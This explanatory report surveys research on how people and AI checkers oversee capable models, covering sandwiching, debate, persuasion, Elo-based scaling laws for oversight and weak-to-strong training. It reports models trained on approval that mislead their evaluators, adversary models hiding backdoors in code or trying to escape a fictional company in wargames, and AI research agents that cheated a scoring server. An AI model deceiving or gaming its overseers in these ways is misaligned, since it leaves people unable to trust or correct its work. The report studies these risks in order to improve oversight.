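Researchers who want to test oversight of very capable AI need tasks that the checkers can't do unaided but that someone can still grade. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from experts or their writings, and the experts only grade the results at the end. Everyone would be in the non-experts' position with a model that outperformed all experts, except that no one could tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

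*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could question one of Anthropic's chat models however they liked before answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story.

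| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores by a wide margin. But each group had only five members, and Bowman and colleagues left out one from each who, working alone, had scored far above the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People who oversee an AI on a problem nobody has solved get no such feedback.

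The participants' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Their combined vote gave 99% confidence in its answers to 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

The model in this experiment had 52 billion parameters and was much weaker than current ones. Participants learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic, which would be a poor rule for a model that wins mathematics contests. But the participants were paid non-experts, who are still typical of many people who use AI.

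Sandwiching has also become harder to arrange. The best model now outscores the experts on GPQA Diamond, so they can't grade its answers from their own knowledge. The laboratory head can still use sandwiching on a small scale, in a specialty where one senior colleague knows more than the model. Her junior staff could review the model's answers, and that colleague could grade their decisions.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

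*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants overall may have done well mostly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it doesn't require them to recognise a bad answer.

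For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most participants knew little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options. Participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. It was right on exactly three-quarters of the questions.

In one experiment, 192 people recruited online discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with the AI. Rough estimates from the published figures are that participants accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. About 80% of the answers they accepted were therefore right, compared with 75% of all the AI's answers, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting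 wrong ones. Some of those gains were also luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases where a participant overruled a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation.

Half the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did improve their accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong. A test that reported only overall accuracy would have missed this benefit.

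The other experiment gave checkers much better conditions. The researchers selected 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online without other AI. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

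This came close to testing an AI critic, but the list contained questions about the answer instead of faults in it. It therefore doesn't test Leike's claim that people can easily confirm a bug once a second AI has found it.

Ten other people did the same research without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two scored lower than almost all of them. Scores varied much less in the assisted groups, as one would expect if most people adopted the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI made no difference, but without their scores, 74% on difficult legal and medical questions might have looked like a success for AI-assisted checking.

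More worrying, the participants were surer of the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, and a current model would get many more of these questions right. The freelancers resemble real reviewers fairly well, since they had time, internet access and money at stake.

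Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together usually beat both when people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The systems in these experiments are even older, but the pattern suggests that a human check adds least where the AI has the largest advantage.

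### Let two AIs argue

In a *debate*, two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The results have been mixed. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts, but debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

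In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only explored the idea. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

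Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group also started lower. The percentages imply that it had 92 members, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67% for their final score, so we can't rule out that they ended up no better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

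An adviser that argues for a falsehood half the time gives unusually poor help. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. People who copied its answers would have done far better than those who read the debates. Debate might still help people catch the roughly 15% it got wrong, but this experiment couldn't measure that because it didn't have people check answers that an AI had chosen for itself. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method had helped human judges more than a leading model did by arguing for the answer it believed.

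Carro and colleagues also looked at groups of judges. When they combined several people's decisions and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). The laboratory head could therefore ask three reviewers to decide separately, then count their votes without holding a meeting.

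Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. A reviewer's confidence can therefore help identify which of her decisions are more likely to be right, even if it is too high, as it was in 2022.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. The models it tested are now old, and Opus 4.5 is several versions behind the current Claude. The judges in both studies were members of the public, so we can infer little about specialists who review work in their own field.

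### When the AI's advantage acts on the checker

In most real reviews, the reviewer sees one answer and one explanation, with no second AI arguing the other side. The model that wrote them was often trained partly on human approval.

#### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects the people who check the model. Evaluators judged answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after this training.

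Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, and from 42.9% to 58.5% on one version of the reading task. Each reading question had two options, so 58.5% is worse than guessing at random.

The false acceptance rate on that reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and on programming it rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. Wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing, although nobody had intended this.

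The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Developers now also train models on problems that a program can grade, where pleasing people brings no reward. The checkers were 35 freelancers with three minutes per question and ten students with ten minutes per program, so they resemble hurried reviewers more than careful ones. The study is good evidence that training a model on people's approval can make their checks of its work less reliable, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a current model.

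#### Persuasion

A model can also be persuasive just because it writes a lot quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a member of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a person who argued for it.

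The AI outperformed every group of people the researchers tried, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers then let 43 of these debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

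That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had originally taken about 95 seconds to write 54. With similar limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limits also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

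People could barely tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much closer to today's models than those in most experiments on checking.

The participants resemble reviewers less closely. They gave opinions on policy, where there is no answer key, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. The fading matters less for a reviewer, who usually decides on the same day. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased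 it by about 7 pence, so the effect can extend from opinions to immediate decisions about money.

The laboratory head could limit the model's case for its plan to one page, with a source for each claim. This might make her reviewers harder to persuade, though the researchers tested only how a limit affected political opinions. One page would also leave out details the reviewers need, so she should let them request more.

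#### Confidence without competence

A reviewer who knows she can't judge an answer can ask for help, but people don't always know when they can't. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, followed students and staff at a German university campus who used ChatGPT to solve problems. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on a simple percentage problem to 47.8% on the most complex one, which involved finding the best solution under several constraints. On that problem, belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Participants were 13.8 points less sure that they could prove their answers correct, so they seem to have had some sense of the difficulty.

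This is weak evidence. The last of the three surveys had only 23 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for its score of 47.8% runs from about 29% to 67%. The study had no comparison group without AI. Only participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their confidence, while the accuracy figure may cover everyone, so part of the gap between confidence and accuracy could reflect differences between the two groups. The participants were everyday ChatGPT users, much like today's, but they were solving short mathematical problems for a survey, with little at stake.

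#### Vigilance

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on automation to argue that reviewers also check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of the few that remain. His paper is theoretical, and the older research he cites mostly concerns systems quite unlike a language model. Time pressure also reduces checking. He cites evidence that patent examiners given less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less likely to be valid.

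Naito adds that an institution learns only from the errors it catches. In the invented example, the checkers caught 35 errors per 1,000 answers from the weaker AI and one from the better AI. A manager who counted catches would conclude that the AI had become 35 times more reliable, although errors had fallen only from 50 to 10 per 1,000.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem in people who supervise AI agents. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading what she approves. People are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. Over time, those who leave the work to an AI lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. The paper discusses current systems, but it reviews other researchers' findings and reports no new experiment. It recommends rotating reviewers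 and giving them regular practice at the task itself, but does not test how much either would help.

Vigilance makes the laboratory head's test harder to design. If half of the answers are wrong, her reviewers will expect errors and look for them, and the test will overstate how many they catch in ordinary work. She could test them more realistically by slipping plans with known faults into the normal queue, after telling them that she will sometimes do this. If 2% of the plans have planted faults, the reviewers have to read 2,000 plans to give her 40 results, and her laboratory will never consider nearly that many. At 10% they have to read 400, which is still a lot, and they will be somewhat more alert than usual, but finding a planted fault now and then may keep them looking for real ones.

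## Estimate how checking changes as the gap widens

The laboratory head's test measures the share of mistakes her reviewers catch in this year's model, but she also needs to know how fast that share will fall as models improve. The most direct study of this had weaker AI systems try to catch stronger ones and measured the results with a rating system from chess.

### Turn a gap in ability into a chance of success

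An *Elo rating* is a score for players of a game in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins how often. If a checker has a rating of *C* and the adversary it is trying to catch has a rating of *A*, then

checker's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *C*) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A checker who is 100 points behind has a 36% chance of winning, and one who is 400 points behind has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%.

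Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model played both sides and got a separate rating for each, since a model may be better at hiding a fault than at finding one. The measure of general ability was each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

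They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. A toddler who can't make a legal chess move loses every game, and becoming slightly cleverer doesn't help. Past some minimum, more general ability brings more skill. In a simple game such as noughts and crosses, players eventually reach perfect play and can't improve further. If *g* is general ability, the game rating is

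- the floor, if *g* is below *g*₁
- the floor + slope × (*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- the ceiling, if *g* is above *g*₂

All three stages appeared in a counting game the researchers used as a trial. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. A player who knows this can't lose from that position, however clever the opponent is, and checking a certificate works the same way.

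### Why the slope matters as much as the gap

Suppose that a checker and an adversary of equal general ability are evenly matched at a game. If the adversary then becomes stronger and the checker doesn't,

checker's deficit in the game = adversary's slope × general gap

With a slope of 1, a general gap of 400 points is also 400 points in the game, and the checker wins 9% of the time. With a slope of 0.25, the same general gap is only 100 points in the game, and the checker wins 36% of the time. At that slope, the adversary would need a general lead of 1,600 points to reduce the checker's win rate to 9%. So you can't tell whether oversight of a model will work if you know only how far ahead it is in general.

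The four games had quite different slopes.

| Game | What the checker has to do | How ratings change with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improve, checkers faster |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Judges improve, debaters hardly at all |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the adversary has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster but from a lower start |
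| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Checkers improve, adversaries more slowly if at all |

In three of the games, checkers gain more from general ability than adversaries do. That is encouraging if the checkers are AI systems that improve every year. But people's ability barely changes from year to year, so a human reviewer without AI help doesn't benefit from the checkers' steep slope, and only the adversary's slope matters for her.

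Backdoor Code, the exception, is less worrying than its slopes suggest. More capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but the working backdoors were no harder to detect. The adversaries' ratings rose because they failed less often at the programming, and those failures counted against them whether or not anyone was checking.

### Use a chain of overseers

A person who can't check a very strong model might still be able to check one slightly stronger than herself. If that model passes, it could check a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*, and Shah and colleagues call it *bootstrapping* in Google DeepMind's safety plan.

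Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. If both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal,

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D* / *n* − *B*) / 400))]^*n*

where *D* is the total general gap and *n* is the number of steps. *B* is how far the game favours the checker, measured as the checker's lead in game rating over an adversary of the same general ability. This table applies the formula to a general gap of 800 points in two invented games.

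| Steps | Even game (*B* = 0) | Game that favours the checker (*B* = 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 65% |

In the game that favours the checker, smaller steps make each check much safer, and four steps nearly triple the chance of success. With eight steps, the added chances to fail outweigh that benefit. In the even game, the checker is at a disadvantage at every step, so adding steps lowers the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in an even game. In a game that very strongly favours the checker, the best step size is about 174 points.

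The researchers then applied the method to their own games, using the fitted slopes and the best number of steps for each. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate and 9.4% in Wargames, with Mafia and Backdoor Code in between. Wargames had the lowest estimate even though its slopes favour checkers, because the checker starts too far behind for a steep slope to compensate.

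Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Players who act at random in the other games almost never win, so comparing success rates across the games makes Debate look much better than it is. In a blog post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers write that success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. That can't apply to Debate, where success levels off near 50% in the paper.

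The risk of a failure also grows if people have to repeat the process for each new system. Even with a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of succeeding seven times in a row is only 48%. The researchers compare their results with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the American requirement that the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

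### How far to trust the estimates

The percentages for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The 14 models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no model faced another more than 274 points stronger. The researchers extended their fitted lines and assumed that neither side would reach its ceiling. The best model was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

Other choices affect the slopes themselves. Each Mafia game had five villagers and one Mafia player, and the researchers expect that different numbers could change the result. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided who won each wargame, so a player could do well by writing plans that appealed to it. A high Arena rating partly reflects how much people like a model's answers, and a single rating hides differences between skills. Those differences also made it hard to place people on the same scale as models.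 The calculation for the chain also assumes that its steps are independent, but one failure could make the next more or less likely.

The researchers had told the adversary models to deceive. An honest model also makes mistakes, but it doesn't try to make them hard to find, so its work may be easier to check than the work in these games. Training on human approval can remove some of this difference by making mistakes harder to find, as the earlier experiment with convincing wrong answers showed.

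The study's percentages apply to AI players in four games, and nobody knows what Arena rating a molecular biologist would have, so the study's most useful contribution is its method. The laboratory head can estimate a slope without that rating by giving the same reviewers work from successive models on the same kind of task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that her reviewers catch 28 of 40 mistakes by last year's model and 22 of 40 by this year's. The odds of catching a mistake fall from 2.3 to 1.2, a loss of 112 Elo points. If the reviewers lose another 112 points next year, they will catch about 39% of mistakes. But with only 40 mistakes per model, the 95% confidence interval for that forecast runs from about 13% to 73%, even if the trend continues. She would need more mistakes or more generations of models before she could rely on the forecast. Until then, she should repeat the test whenever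 she changes models.

### Train a strong model with a weak teacher

People can also respond to a widening gap by finding ways to train a strong model well despite its teacher's mistakes. Ansh, a researcher writing on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this and better checking address the same problem and that researchers should combine them. For example, a person comparing two answers could first ask the model to criticise both, and developers could then train only on the comparisons she felt sure about.

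In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the stronger model ends up more accurate than its teacher. Researchers measure this by the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (trained student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers instead of its teacher's answers. The result is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if the teacher's mistakes don't lower the student's score.

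Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. The teachers had already been trained on each task and averaged 79.2%. The students were larger but had not been trained on the tasks, and they averaged 75.1%. Students trained on the teachers' labels reached 82.5%, while those trained on correct answers reached 86.3%. Training on the teachers' labels therefore recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the teachers' score and the score with correct answers, or 46% of the gap.

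Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They found that a GPT-4-level model could recover a substantial fraction of the gap with only a GPT-2-level model as its teacher, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

#### Why a student can beat its teacher

The usual explanation is that the strong model has most of the knowledge it needs from earlier training, and the labels only show it which task to do. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues found gains even when they kept the strong model's internal representations fixed and trained only a simple layer on top, and larger gains when they trained the whole model.

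The student is likely to learn its teacher's consistent mistakes but largely ignore the random ones, as a model that learns from scientists' estimates keeps only the error they share. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first, then stops improving at a limit set by its teacher's bias, and more labels from the same teacher don't remove that limit. In some experiments on language models, too many labels eventually ended the gain.

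Replacing the weak teacher with a person calls for caution. A strong model has read an enormous amount of human writing, so it may find people's typical mistakes easier to predict, and therefore to copy, than a small model's.

#### The newest results

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve the training methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000.

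The agents could send each idea to a server that returned its score, so they may have found methods that suited one particular pair of models and one set of chat tasks. Results on other tasks and models are a fairer test. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its commercial training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, although it tried only one idea with a simple scoring method.

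In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. That seems right for problems with a clear score. But calculating the score requires correct answers, which people won't have for the work they most need help supervising. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts.

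Even if the method worked perfectly, the laboratory head couldn't tell which of her model's plans were bad, though the model might design better experiments than the people who trained it. The method may also fail on a model that deliberately undermines its own training. Ansh doesn't see how researchers could become confident that it would work on such a model, though he doesn't consider this fatal.

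He suggests relying less on weak teachers by training models on hard subjects that people can judge well, in the hope that good behaviour will carry over to an equally hard subject that people judge badly. His example is designing secure cryptography, which may be about as hard as AI safety research but which people have worked on much more. This would avoid the step from easy to hard questions, where Kordi and colleagues found that the benefits of training usually fade. It still requires good behaviour to transfer between subjects, and he offers his view as an intuition, without an experiment to support it.

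### Why a second AI may miss the same mistakes

Both chains and AI assistants depend on one AI detecting another's mistakes. A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will detect them. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A second AI, which is 90% accurate in both columns, answers the same questions and flags every answer that differs from its own.

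| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer from both | 3 | 60 |
| Model's mistakes that the checker flags | 97 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right answers that the checker flags | 90 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Questions on which the two agree | 81% | 92% |

The two AIs agree more often in the second column, which a user might find reassuring, but the checker finds fewer than half as many mistakes. Adding more checkers may not help. If three checkers each miss 10% of mistakes, only one mistake in 1,000 gets past all of them when their misses are independent, but 10% still get through when they all miss the same ones.

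#### Measure how similar two models are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if their first choices differ. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and every question has *k* options,

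chance agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / (*k* − 1)

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%. CAPA is therefore 0 in the first column, and (0.92 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.57, in the second. An older measure, error consistency, counts only whether both models are right or both are wrong, so it treats two different wrong answers as agreement, even though the difference would alert a checker.

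#### What the measure shows

AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. In one study, nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the answer key. The marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with similarity to the judge. This is partly because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41%.

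Students also gained less from teachers that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. A teacher that makes different mistakes can pass on knowledge the student lacks. On questions that the weak teacher got right and the student got wrong after training on correct answers, the student was right 42.2% of the time when trained by the teacher instead.

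Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more.

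Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, since the best models will agree on the correct answer even when the key is wrong. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and all the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. Two models that pick the same wrong option in an exam may still make different mistakes in a long experimental plan. The best-supported finding is that judges favour similar models, which held for all nine judges.

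Lu and colleagues' results suggested choosing a checker from a different family than the model that did the work. These results also suggest that a different developer may not be enough, so the laboratory head should measure how much the models' mistakes overlap on tasks she can grade herself. In the example, an unrelated checker that is only 80% accurate would flag about 93 of the 100 mistakes, compared with 40 for the 90% accurate checker that shares the model's mistakes. It would also flag 180 right answers instead of 40, so it is the better choice only if acting on a bad answer is much worse than looking into a false alarm.

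People and models agree only moderately about which questions are hard, so by the same reasoning, her own scientists may still notice mistakes that two AIs share, even once they are less accurate than the AI checker. She can test this by giving them a mix of correct answers and known mistakes that the AI checker missed, and counting how many of the mistakes they catch.

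## Sort capabilities by whether people can check them

The laboratory head's tests cover only experimental plans. For other work, the AI's skill relative to people's and the available checks can be very different. The table lists several kinds of work, starting with the easiest to check.

| Kind of work | AI's standing against people | Available check | Cost and delay of the check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
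| Mathematics with a formal proof | Companies claim to have solved problems that people had not | A program checks every step, and a person reads the statement | Up to days of computing to write the proof, then a short read | Strong that the results are correct |
| Mathematics without a formal proof | The same claims | Experts read the argument | Months or years for a major result | Weak until the experts finish |
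| Software | Writes most new code at some companies | Automated tests, review and use | Tests are quick, review takes staff time, and some faults stay hidden | Good on how much people review, poor on hidden faults |
| Empirical research | Good at engineering, poor at open questions | Specialists grade the work or repeat it | Days of expert time per paper, and longer to repeat it | Two papers, graded in depth |
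| Forecasting | Ahead of experts in some narrow tests | Wait for the outcome | Almost no work, but as long as the forecast covers | Thin |
| Conceptual research and long-range strategy | Unknown | Argument, and for strategy the eventual outcome | Years, or never | Mostly opinion |
| Alignment research | Ahead on one task with a score, otherwise unknown | A mixture of all these checks | Some answers come only after release, when a mistake could do great harm | One scored experiment and many arguments |

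### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

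Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Some of the revisions only clarified conditions, but people had only had one day to look for mistakes, so there are probably more.

Suppose each family has one main result and an expert needs a month to check each one without a formal proof. Checking them all would take about 18 years of expert work, while producing all 372 took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of computing. A month may be too short, since major results usually need months or years of review.

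News reports disagree about how much checking has happened. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, while International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the group's role as advising on how to publish, which makes an endorsement less likely.

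Anthropic has shown that AI can also supply the missing formal proofs, at least for a theorem that people have already proved. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them found a critical gap, which Wiles took a year to repair. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of the repaired proof into Lean in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher.

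Nobody needs to read all 13 million lines of the result. Lean checked the steps, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Lean's main library. The work used about six billion output tokens, but smaller projects can need far fewer resources. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalised another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

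Formalising a new proof may be harder, because no one knows in advance whether it is right. If the agents fail, the proof may have a gap or the agents may not be good enough. Even a successful formalisation doesn't show that a result is new or important.

It also doesn't show how much help the AI had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. Mathematicians can therefore be certain that a result is correct but unsure how far ahead of them the AI is.

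### Software

Programmers can run automated tests in seconds, but they also rely on colleagues to read each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

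The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Given the growth in the total, that works out to roughly nine times as many changes going through without any human review. The share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to about 84%.

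Developers at the company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. The lost reviews may have been catching little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and can't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* cites 2025 tests by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use.

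### Compare the oversight people could do with what they do

The company could have had people review every change if it had hired more reviewers or accepted less code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe this kind of situation with three quantities:

- *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs.
- *Oversight capacity* is how much people could carry out with their expertise, time and tools.
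- *Oversight achieved* is how much they actually carry out.

The *oversight gap* is the demand for oversight minus the oversight achieved. It excludes capacity because an organisation may leave capacity unused to save money or through negligence.

Suppose that every change at the software company needed a written comment from a person. Reviewers used to comment on 39 of every 100 changes, which left 61 without a comment. In the time it took to make those 100 changes, the company now makes 310, and reviewers comment on about 65, which leaves about 245 without one. Reviewers comment on two-thirds more changes than before, but the number without a comment has quadrupled. That increase overstates the problem if many changes are trivial, or if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the developers did.

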